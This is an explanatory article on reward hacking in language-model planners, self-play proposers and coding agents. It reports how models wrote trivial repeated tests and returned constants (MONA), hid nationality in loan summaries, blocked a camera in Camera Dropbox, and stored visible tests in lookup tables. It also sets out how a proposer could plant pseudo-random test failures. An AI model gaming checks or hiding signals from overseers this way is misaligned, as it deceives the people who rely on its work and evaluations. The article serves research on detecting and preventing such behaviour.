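# Degenerate and Reward-Hacked Subgoals in Trained Language-Model Planners

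## Planners, executors and the reward between them

A degenerate subgoal is an intermediate objective that contributes nothing to planning. The problem arises in language-model agents, which act in an environment such as a code repository, a website or a simulated house by writing one action at a time and reading the result. Some of these agents have a planner that sets a subgoal and an executor that acts on it, after which the planner sets the next. Developers can train both by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more or less frequent according to a numerical reward. If the reward counts completed subgoals, or is only loosely tied to finishing the task, the planner can learn to set subgoals that are trivial, redundant or irrelevant. The executor can likewise learn to pass a subgoal's check without bringing the task closer to completion.

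The two-level design is much older than language models. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy picks among sub-policies that each control the agent for a stretch of time. A policy turns the agent's current situation into probabilities over its next move; in a language-model agent, the policy is the model. This hierarchy can reduce a task of several hundred moves to a handful of high-level decisions, which makes it easier to plan and to trace a failure to the decision behind it. However, Klissarov and colleagues point out that a decomposition that suits the problem badly can slow learning or lead to a suboptimal policy.

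### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020) is a simulated household that an agent can control through text commands. In its Heat & Place tasks, the agent has to find an object, heat it in the microwave and put it in a named location. One such task, "put a heated mug in the cabinet", is enough to introduce all the terms.

The planner is the model, or the part of a model's output, that sets subgoals. To put a heated mug in the cabinet, it might write "find a mug", then "heat the mug", then "put the mug in the cabinet". A subgoal normally takes several actions, since finding a mug can mean opening several cupboards. The executor is the model, or the part of a model's output, that chooses those actions, such as "go to the countertop" or "take the mug". One model can fill both roles. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a single model write three things at every turn: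 whether to keep the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. Other systems use separate models, and a planner that starts subagents to do the work is called an orchestrator. A frozen executor is one whose weights stay fixed while the planner trains.

The subgoal check decides whether a subgoal such as "heat the mug" counts as achieved. It can be a rule that reads the simulator's state, a test, a second model that judges the transcript or, at its weakest, the executor's own report. A subgoal can end before the check passes, because the executor can run out of steps or the planner can drop the subgoal.

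A check can also give credit for the wrong thing. Shridhar and colleagues divide "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three conditions: some object has been in the microwave, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that leaves a cold potato there meets one of the three conditions. That is a sensible measure of partial success, but if it were used as a training reward, the agent would earn a third of the full reward for a cold potato.

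The task reward depends only on the final outcome. *Multi²* (2026) describes ALFWorld's feedback as sparse because only completing the instruction counts as success. The subgoal reward is given when a subgoal passes its check, regardless of what happens afterwards. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish it from the environment's reward because it is internal to the agent. Developers add it because an agent may take dozens of actions before receiving any feedback, and a single number at the end gives little indication of which action mattered.

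### How training shifts the planner

In the basic method that OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes, training samples attempts from the current policy, raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return (the total reward of the attempt), and lowers the probability of actions that led to a lower one. Suppose a planner writes subgoal A with probability p and subgoal B with probability 1 − p, and the two earn R_A and R_B on average. If a single parameter sets p through the usual logistic curve, the slope of expected reward in that parameter is

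p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

Training moves the parameter up that slope, so the planner becomes more likely to write whichever subgoal earns more reward. Whether the subgoal helps with the mug affects the update only through R_A and R_B. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a subgoal that the planner almost never writes produces almost no update, however good it is. OpenAI's guide includes a related warning that the update favours rewards the policy has already found and may trap it in a local optimum.

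Suppose the planner can start the mug task with one of two subgoals. The numbers here are invented. Subgoal A, "look around the kitchen", passes its check 99% of the time, and the task then succeeds 30% of the time. Subgoal B, "heat the mug", passes 60% of the time. The task succeeds 70% of the time when B passes and 20% of the time when it fails, so the overall success rate under B is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. A finished task gives a reward of 1. A passed check also gives a reward of 1, multiplied by a weight λ when the two rewards are mixed.

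| Reward | A: "look around" | B: "heat the mug" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal reward alone | 0.99 | 0.60 | A |
| Task reward alone | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| Task + 0.25 × subgoal | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
| Task + 1 × subgoal | 1.29 | 1.10 | A |

The mixed reward starts to favor A when 0.30 + 0.99λ exceeds 0.50 + 0.60λ, which happens once λ passes 0.20/0.39, or about 0.51. This threshold is the gap in task success divided by the gap in pass rates, so it depends on the executor. If the executor heated the mug 90% of the time, task success under B would rise to 65% and the threshold to about 3.9. If it heated the mug only 30% of the time, task success under B would fall to 35% and the threshold to about 0.07. A weight that is safe with a competent executor can therefore be far too high with a weak one, and executors are usually weak early in training.

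Outcome gating, which gives the subgoal reward only when the whole task succeeds, removes most of A's advantage. At λ = 1, A gets at most 0.60 and B gets 0.92, because 42% of B's runs both pass the check and finish the task. With the original numbers, B stays ahead at any λ. Gating can still fail, because a subgoal that nearly always passes earns its reward on nearly every successful run, while a harder one misses it whenever the task succeeds by some other route. With the 30% executor, A overtakes B at a λ of roughly 0.56, even under gating.

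### What counts as gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They attribute such cases to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse by finding a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

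Their example of a boat-racing game is closer to subgoal rewards. The designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, to encourage it towards the finish, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards like these can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns each state a score and rewards the agent for the change in score, so a loop back to the same state earns zero in total, ignoring the discounting of later rewards. Subgoal rewards given for every passed check do not cancel out in this way.

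*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy reward is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true one. The subgoal reward in the mug example is hackable by this definition, because moving from B to A raises it from 0.60 to 0.99 but cuts task success from 50% to 30%.

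Papers differ on how reward hacking relates to specification gaming. *Detecting Proxy Gaming* treats the two terms as synonyms. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) regards specification gaming as the broader phenomenon and reserves reward hacking for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism. A slightly narrower sense of reward hacking suits trained planners. Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its designer wanted, and it is reward hacking when the model learned it from a training reward.

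By that definition, a useless subgoal counts as gaming only if it earns reward. Five of the failures below occur in the planner, and the last occurs in the executor.

- Trivial subgoals. "Look around the kitchen" passes almost whatever the executor does. Under a subgoal reward this is plain specification gaming. Under the task reward alone the same subgoal wastes some steps and earns nothing for it, so it is merely a poor plan.
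- Redundant subgoals. The planner writes "find a mug" when the mug is already in hand, or splits one step into several near-copies. This is gaming if each copy pays. Ten rounds of "look around the kitchen" would collect about 9.9λ in the invented example, and the mixed reward would then flip at a λ of about 0.02. Where copies earn nothing, repetition is a sign of a planner that has lost track of what has happened.
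- Irrelevant subgoals. "Wash the fork" demands real work and the check may be perfectly accurate, but the fork has nothing to do with the mug. A reward for any completed subgoal makes this gaming. A planner that misread the instruction can write the same line with no reward in play.
- Subgoals credited without contributing. Suppose the executor would have heated the mug and put it away under any plan at all. The task reward still arrives, and training attaches it to whatever the planner wrote. The resemblance to gaming is strong, but the task got done, which is what the task reward was for. The shortfall lies in a further aim, a planner that helps, which the reward never measured. In the formula above R_A equals R_B, so training has no reason to favour the useful plan and its quality can drift.
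- Subgoals replaced every turn. The planner swaps "find a mug" for something new after a single action, so that the subgoal becomes a caption on that action. If each new subgoal can earn a payment, frequent replacement is gaming. With only a task reward there is nothing extra to collect, and the failure is a collapse of the two levels into one, which may leave task success unharmed.
- Passing the check without progress. The check for "heat the mug" looks only at whether the microwave has run, and the executor runs it empty. This always fits the definition of specification gaming, since the check passes and the mug is cold. It counts as reward hacking only if the subgoal reward taught the executor to do it; an untrained executor can also stumble through a faulty check by accident.

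### Learned failures and ordinary bad planning

A bad subgoal from a trained planner is weak evidence that training caused it, because language models plan badly even before they are trained on any reward. Peng and colleagues tested two small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld before training. On Heat & Place tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 3.5% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model never succeeded. Models at that level will produce useless steps of every kind on the list above. They also give the example of an agent with no explicit subgoals that heads for the cabinet before picking up and cleaning the cup that belongs there, an ordering error that involves no subgoal reward.

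A gap between partial credit and finished tasks is weak evidence of reward hacking by itself, because any agent that often completes only part of a task will show one. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, to imitate expert demonstrations, with no reward signal. In the visual version of the household environment, on Heat & Place tasks set in rooms it had seen in training, BUTLER met 38% of the goal conditions but completed only 17% of the tasks.

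Showing that the subgoal reward caused a subgoal to spread requires a comparison, such as how often the planner writes "look around the kitchen" before, during and after training. If the share rises along with the subgoal reward while task success stalls or falls, the reward is a likely cause. A second training run with the same models and tasks but only the task reward gives better evidence. If the subgoal spreads under the mixed reward but stays rare under the task reward alone, the subgoal reward is very probably responsible.

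Even then, the executor needs checking. In the invented example, if the executor can heat the mug only 20% of the time, task success under B falls to 30%, the same as under A. With a weaker executor, "look around the kitchen" is the better opening by task reward, and a planner that settles on it has chosen well for that executor. A planner can also settle on A under a pure task reward because it hardly ever tried B, which is a failure of exploration.

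The seven cases, in order, are a model that passes tests it wrote itself; self-play in which a proposer sets tasks for a solver; Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, which started subagents with nothing to do; EAGLET, where plans earn reward because the executor is strong; subgoals that are replaced at every step, in HiPER's setting and in the older option-critic method; Goedel-Code-Prover, which scores how a proof is broken into lemmas; and executors that collect subgoal rewards without making progress.

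## A model that writes its own tests and then passes them

In test-driven development, a programmer writes the tests for a program before the program itself. A language model that works this way sets its own subgoals and writes the check for them, because each test states something the code must do and running the tests determines whether the code passes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training experiment around this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. The experiment simulates a developer who cannot reliably tell whether a program is correct and so depends on the model for part of the evaluation.

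Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted each problem in two steps. In the test-writing step, it read a short programming problem, such as deciding whether three side lengths make an isosceles triangle, and wrote ten tests that each paired an input with an expected output. In the coding step, it read the problem and its own tests and wrote a Python function. The problems came from a cleaned and extended version of the public collection Mostly Basic Python Problems, and the researchers used 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem also had ten to twenty reference tests, which the researchers used to measure true correctness and kept out of the reward.

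Gemini could already solve problems this simple, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This lowered its starting performance and left room for improvement. They suspect that the prompt affected what the model tried during training. But the prompt does not explain the failure, because ordinary reinforcement learning also led to weak tests without it.

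### The reward for each step

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The rating was the average score across all the tests, plus a small extra term that encouraged the model to write the ten requested. The rater's instructions did not mention coverage (how much of the problem the tests exercise), so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks. Farquhar and colleagues left this gap on purpose, to imitate an overseer who can judge only part of the work.

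The reward for the coding step was the fraction of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. For typical answers the length penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0, so it could matter as much as the pass rate. The test-writing reward had a weight of 0.1 relative to the coding reward, and there was no task reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the sum of both rewards:

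r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂)

Here s₁ is the problem, a₁ the tests, s₂ the problem with the tests attached and a₂ the code. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. An easy suite raises that sum because the code passes more often and because shorter code is enough to pass. Training therefore makes easy suites more common.

### From narrow tests to empty ones

At the start of training, the model's tests were mostly correct but somewhat narrow, and its code contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps the code had improved, but the tests were already narrower than those of a model trained with the researchers' alternative method. For a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an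 empty string. The other model's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both suites contained some wrong expected outputs.

After about 500 steps the failure was obvious. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its function returned the input unchanged. A correct solution needed only Python's built-in sorting function, which adds eight characters and increases the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training the model settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant. In the *MONA* blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these "softball" tests. As subgoals they are degenerate in two ways, because each test is trivial and nine of the ten are redundant.

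Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training produced high total reward but low scores on the reference tests. They show both measures as training curves and give no percentages in the text, so the size of the gap is less clear than its direction.

The length penalty probably made things worse. The researchers added it because the model sometimes wrote a long chain of if-else statements that matched each test input and returned the expected output. The penalty discouraged this, but it also favoured trivial programs over correct ones, and a trivial program passes only if the tests are trivial too.

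### What MONA changes

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Myopic optimization means that training adjusts each step only for the reward that arrives at that step. Non-myopic approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer gives as part of the immediate reward. In state s, training favours the action a that maximises

r_instant(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

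Farquhar and colleagues removed future rewards from the update by splitting each two-step attempt into two one-step attempts, so the coding reward affected only the code. They kept the rater and the rewards the same as in ordinary training, so the only difference was whether the coding reward reached the test-writing step. They used the test rating as the approval score, rather than adding a separate one, because good tests matter only for the code that follows.

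They support the change with a theorem about control incentives. In their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can influence that thing and, through it, a reward used in training. Under ordinary training, the tests influence the code and its pass rate, and the pass rate counts towards the update for the tests. Under MONA, the pass rate does not count towards that update, so the model gains nothing at the test-writing step from making its later work easier.

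An invented example shows how much depends on the rater. Suppose a varied suite leads to a 200-character program that passes 80% of the tests, for a coding reward of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40. Ten copies of an easy test lead to a 60-character program that passes them all, for a reward of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. A rater who judges only correctness gives both suites 1. A rater who mildly prefers variety gives the varied suite 0.95 and the repeated test 0.85. The table leaves out discounting and the reward for the number of tests, which is the same for both suites.

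| Reward that shapes the test-writing step | Varied tests | One easy test, ten times | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, strict rater | 0.500 | 0.980 | Repeated test |
| Ordinary training, rater with a taste for variety | 0.495 | 0.965 | Repeated test |
| MONA, strict rater | 0.100 | 0.100 | Neither |
| MONA, rater with a taste for variety | 0.095 | 0.085 | Varied tests |

Under ordinary training, the rating can change the sum by at most 0.1, while the easy test gains 0.48 in the coding step. The weight on the rating would have to exceed 4.8, or 48 times its actual value, for the varied suite to score higher. Under MONA, a small difference in the rating is enough to favor the varied suite, because the gain in the coding step is not counted.

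The model trained with MONA earned a lower total reward but did better on the reference tests. After about 500 steps it made far fewer mistakes, and it solved the sorting problem by sorting the list. The researchers checked that both models tried weak tests during training, so the MONA model had come across the trick but did not learn it.

### Why the model still wrote good tests

Removing the incentive to write weak tests does not create an incentive to write good ones. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests would earn full marks for correctness even under MONA, and that they are the shortest and simplest to write.

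Lindner expected the model to avoid trivial tests even if the rater judged only correctness, because the model does not tend to write them at the start and training would not push it towards them. But he thought the more likely explanation was that the language-model rater also gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive suites, although its instructions did not ask for this. The team never ran an experiment that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the rater as a fair model of a human who cannot fully evaluate the tests but would find ten identical ones strange.

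The same rater scored the tests in ordinary training and did not prevent the failure there, so its preference for variety cannot explain the difference between the two methods. That preference may still explain why MONA produced good tests rather than mediocre ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the later reward caused the weak tests, but weaker evidence that cutting off that reward would be enough with a rater without that preference.

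### The overseer's foresight

A broader objection is that MONA moves the difficulty to the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the final result shows which early actions were useful. Under MONA the overseer has to predict this, and any mistake becomes part of the reward. Filan raised a version of this objection from a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an overseer reads the opening paragraph of a book an AI is writing and imagines the finished work. If the overseer predicts that the book will sell well but misses that it will do so as propaganda, the overseer rewards the first step of a bad plan.

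Lindner accepted that a policy that does this could be optimal even under myopic training, but replied that training is much less likely to find it, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to an overseer and score lower than a sensible alternative. The two agreed that the hack gets through when the overseer foresees the high reward but misses the trick. An overseer who does not foresee the reward will not approve the step that leads to it, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. Lindner thought a human judge was unlikely to foresee the reward and miss the trick, but granted that this could happen if the approval came from a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome.

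One of the paper's own experiments demonstrates the objection. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then to accept or reject each one from the summary alone. In their data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA with a language-model rater avoided this. When the researchers replaced the rater's judgement with the result of a frozen model's loan decision based on the summary, the hidden signal came back, because MONA's approval now depended on the outcome.

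Their remedy is to require that approval reflect how good an action looks to the overseer, without drawing on what happened afterwards. They rank the ways to judge an action by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive option, which they used for the tests, is to judge how useful the action will be to the agent. Prediction markets and simulated outcomes are riskier, and replaying the whole attempt to see its real reward would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

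This reply is convincing for the test-writing experiment, because checking whether a test is correct takes little foresight. When the value of an early step becomes clear only after many later steps, the reply depends mostly on the judgement that bad plans tend to look bad.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game that let the researchers vary the overseer's foresight. The agent should push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees this happen. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Better approval made the intended behaviour more common. Very noisy approval prevented the hack less well than no approval, though without approval the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task.

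*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to this game. Using reference data that came with the original code, it confirmed a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval. It then tried approval from a learned overseer, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best such run showed no hacking but reached the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. These were pilot runs on a reduced budget, and the study attributes the shortfall to too little optimisation. The results suggest that a weak overseer may produce an agent that rarely hacks but also rarely does the intended task, though the study does not cover the test-writing experiment.

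### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on the full sum, because it is not maximising that sum. In the coding experiment this was a benefit, since the measured reward was misleading. A developer with no reference tests would see only that MONA's score was lower.

When the reward is accurate, the loss is real. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The size of the loss depends on the approver. The paper proves that if the approval equals the future reward a given expert would earn, MONA's policy does at least as well as that expert, and is optimal if the expert is. Both results concern the reward measured in training.

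Developers can also let training look a few steps ahead, which tends to improve performance and make hacking more likely. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. He also expected that collecting approval would take more resources than MONA saves in computation. The paper recommends closer monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of its time. Lindner described the coding task as a model of one kind of misalignment and acknowledged that nobody would build a practical coding agent this way.

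### Weak tests beyond the experiment

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. The if-else trick is one example, because the model can write it in the coding step no matter how good the tests are. This is a failure of the executor, which passes the check without solving the problem. Lindner said the trick appeared more often under ordinary training than under MONA, but he did not know why.

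Later coding agents show the same behaviour with tests supplied by someone else. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and a set of visible tests for individual features, then scores the finished software on hidden tests that combine several features. Some agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of implementing the software. Others built features that passed individually but did not share data. The gap between visible and hidden scores measures the same thing as the gap between the model's own tests and the reference tests in the MONA experiment, except that these agents could not make the visible tests easier.

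*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from cases where a wrong program passes because the tests are poorly designed, for example because they cover too few cases. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits leaked information, such as an official solution it finds online. This distinction blurs when a model writes its own tests, because the model itself learned to write tests that cover too little.

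One practical defence is to stop the agent from changing the tests. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), an automated pipeline creates a coding project and its tests, and an agent then writes the implementation. The pipeline restores the original tests before scoring, so the agent cannot pass by editing them. The agent's attempt also helps check the tests, since a test with a wrong expected output will fail even correct code. However, the score does not reveal tests that are too easy, because correct and incorrect code both pass them.

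## Self-play proposers that set tasks for a solver

In the MONA experiment the model wrote its own tests, but the programming problems came from a public collection. In self-play, a model writes the problems too. A proposer model writes a task, a solver model attempts it, and reinforcement learning trains both on the result. Often a single model plays both roles under different prompts. Self-play is attractive because good training problems are scarce and people write them slowly. The proposer resembles a planner because it sets an objective for another policy to meet, and the solver resembles an executor.

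The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. Suppose the solver attempts each task several times, and its solve rate s is the share of attempts that succeed. If the reward is s, the proposer scores highest with tasks the solver never gets wrong, such as 1 + 1, and the solver learns nothing from them. Rewarding agreement between the attempts has the same effect and is slightly worse, because the attempts can agree on a wrong answer. If the reward is 1 − s, the proposer scores highest with tasks the solver never gets right. These can be hard problems, but they can also be impossible problems, garbled problems, or problems whose recorded answer is wrong, and those are much easier to write than hard ones.

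### Rewards that aim for the middle

Most systems therefore pay for tasks somewhere in between. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, trained models of three billion parameters from a single prompt that named a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The solver answers each question N times (four in their runs), and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. Each attempt that matches it earns 1 and the others earn 0. The proposer's reward for a question x is

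R(x) = 0 if all N answers match or no two of them match, and 1 otherwise.

For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, and the proposer's reward is 1 if the solver passes some but not all of them.

Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39% on competition programming problems. These are the best scores within 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they slightly overstate typical performance. Training the proposer accounted for only part of the gain, since the three scores still reached 93%, 56% and 34% when Chen and colleagues never updated it.

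This reward measures disagreement, which can have causes other than difficulty. If a question is so badly worded that the solver splits evenly between two readings, four attempts all match one time in eight, so the question earns 0.875 on average. A clear question that the solver answers correctly 90% of the time, with scattered mistakes, earns about 0.34. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method checks whether a question is reasonable, and that an error the solver makes consistently will reinforce itself. One of their sample problems comes close to such an error. At step 20 the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which has no whole-number answer, and the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. Training rewards this mistake if most attempts round down the same way.

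The other common reward is one minus the solve rate:

R(x) = 1 − s, for 0 < s < 1.

*CompassPlay* (2026) attributes the formula to Absolute Zero, a 2025 self-play system that trains on short Python programs. The formula does not cover tasks that the solver always or never solves, which a developer can penalise or drop. Excluding tasks that are never solved is meant to rule out impossible ones, but a meaningless task that the solver gets right by luck once in eight attempts still earns a reward of 0.875.

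### Filtering the tasks

Another approach is to control which tasks the solver trains on. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with changing the reward. In its main task, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. One four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays both roles. The proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate over eight attempts. The formula makes no exception for a solve rate of zero, so a task the solver never solves earns the full reward.

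The proposer and the solver can each have a grounded reward, which uses the program's real output, or an intrinsic reward, which uses only what the model wrote. A grounded solver earns 1 for giving the real output. An intrinsic solver makes 16 attempts, and each attempt earns the share of the 16 that gave the same answer. A grounded proposer's solve rate is measured against the real output, and an intrinsic proposer's is measured against the output it claimed.

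The data gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it to the training pool only if both runs succeed and print the same output. With the gate off, any response the system can parse enters the pool. Pu and colleagues repeated all their experiments on a small formal language with two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. Every valid program in this language produces exactly one integer, so no program can be ambiguous. The model also had not seen the syntax before.

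| Proposer reward | Solver reward | Gate | Coding | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

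The scores are accuracy on held-out problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the formal language. Every run improved with the gate on, including the one where neither reward used the real output, but every coding run fell almost to zero with the gate off.

The coding runs failed in two ways. The intrinsic solver was rewarded when its attempts agreed, whether or not they were right. The training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so once all 16 attempts agreed, none scored above average and nothing moved the solver away from the shared answer. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy was close to 1, meaning the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost never correct. The grounded solver failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on Python's randomised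 hashing, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects, so the recorded output was only one of several possible outputs. A proposer rewarded for the solver's failures would be expected to produce such meaningless tasks.

The formal language separates the two failures. Intrinsic solvers still got worse there, but grounded solvers stayed near their starting level because the proposer had no ambiguous programs to write. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim fits Python better than the formal language, where they argue that the interpreter acts as a gate. Each formal-language score comes from 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the gains of 0.07 to 0.10 with the gate on are fairly small relative to the noise. The gate also runs the programs, so even the fully intrinsic run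 relied on real execution to choose its tasks.

In the two ungated runs with an intrinsic solver, the solver collapsed sooner on the coding task when the proposer learned from real outputs, although both runs ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since learning from real outputs might be expected to help. Their explanation is that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-formed programs, on which the solver's attempts converge fastest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, and elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. On the formal language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox therefore concerns only how fast the solver collapses on one task, and it disappears when the gate is on.

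Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the rejected programs through the gate. With a 5% leak, accuracy on held-out coding problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but 0.004 with a 40% leak. A broader average that included easier and unrelated problems still looked normal at 40%, so a developer watching that average would have missed the collapse. Training for 150 clean steps before opening a 5% leak did not protect the run. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, against 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate.

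Under the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability, rather than to the execution check, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

The gate rejects programs that behave inconsistently, but not other useless programs. For example, a program that prints a cryptographic hash of its input gives the same output every time, so it would pass the gate. No solver could predict that output by reading the code, so the proposer would earn the full reward.

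### What a cleverer proposer could do

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this kind of strategy in their own system. One agent inserts a bug into a real code repository and weakens the tests to hide it. The other agent, a second role of the same model, sees the removed tests and repairs the code. The reward for inserting a bug is

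- −1 if the bug fails a set of consistency checks;
- −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes it;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The formula rises as s approaches 0 but drops sharply at 0. Because the system measures s from only eight attempts, a very hard bug will often have a measured s of 0, so the proposer does best by aiming for a somewhat higher solve rate. Wei and colleagues put the best true solve rate at around 0.2. Maximizing the formula's expected value over eight attempts gives 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26.

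A proposer that can hit this rate at will has no reason to write useful tasks. If it controls the tests, it can add one that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring repeatable tests does not rule this out, because the test can derive its random number from the text of the solver's code, so the same code always gets the same result but different repairs can get different ones. If the proposer cannot change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver cannot find it. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer a "dominant" challenger and doubt that any rule can exclude it while the proposer is free to write arbitrary programs.

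Their second type, the "tunnel-vision" challenger, sets only valid tasks. It finds one way to make them harder and keeps using it as the solver improves. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can keep adding digits. It can also chain several medium problems together and require the solver to get them all right. The solve rate stays at its target, but the solver practises one narrow skill.

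Both types are theoretical. Wei and colleagues suggest that a proposer unaware of its situation may never find the strategies, however capable it is. In training, when they told the agent only to introduce bugs, it mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better bugs by telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes from the project's history. They also tried a reward that ignored the solve rate and rewarded only passing the consistency checks, and the results were almost the same. They guess that the proposer learns little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. In this system, the checks and instructions mattered more than the solve-rate reward, which is in line with Pu and colleagues' results.

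The full method still improved the model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied real data, and stopping self-play before the proposer moves far from its initial instructions. Stopping early is unusual advice, because self-play in games like chess gets better the longer it runs.

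### Paying for what the solver learns

Tunnel vision is possible because two tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* addresses this by adding a term for structure.

In that 2026 paper, the proposer's reward is the product of a problem's validity, correctness and structure scores, so an invalid problem gets no reward, however hard it is. The structure score compares the problem with those the solver currently finds moderately difficult. This reward did better than a baseline based on the solve rate.

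*CompassPlay* tries to measure a task's training value directly. It takes a verified solution to the proposed task and computes the gradient of the solver's loss on it, which gives the direction in which training on that solution would move the solver's weights. It then computes the same thing for a set of reference problems that represent what the developer wants the solver to learn. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

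R(x) = cos(g(x), g_ref).

The reward is close to 1 when practising the task would also help with the reference problems, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. A task can earn this reward only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

In coding self-play with a seven-billion-parameter model, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The new reward improved average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics over the older reward, one minus the solve rate, with three runs each. On mathematics, the older reward scored 47.7%, against 48.0% for a single run that left the proposer untrained. The new reward takes more compute, and the two performed about equally after 60 GPU-hours each, so its advantage appeared only later in training.

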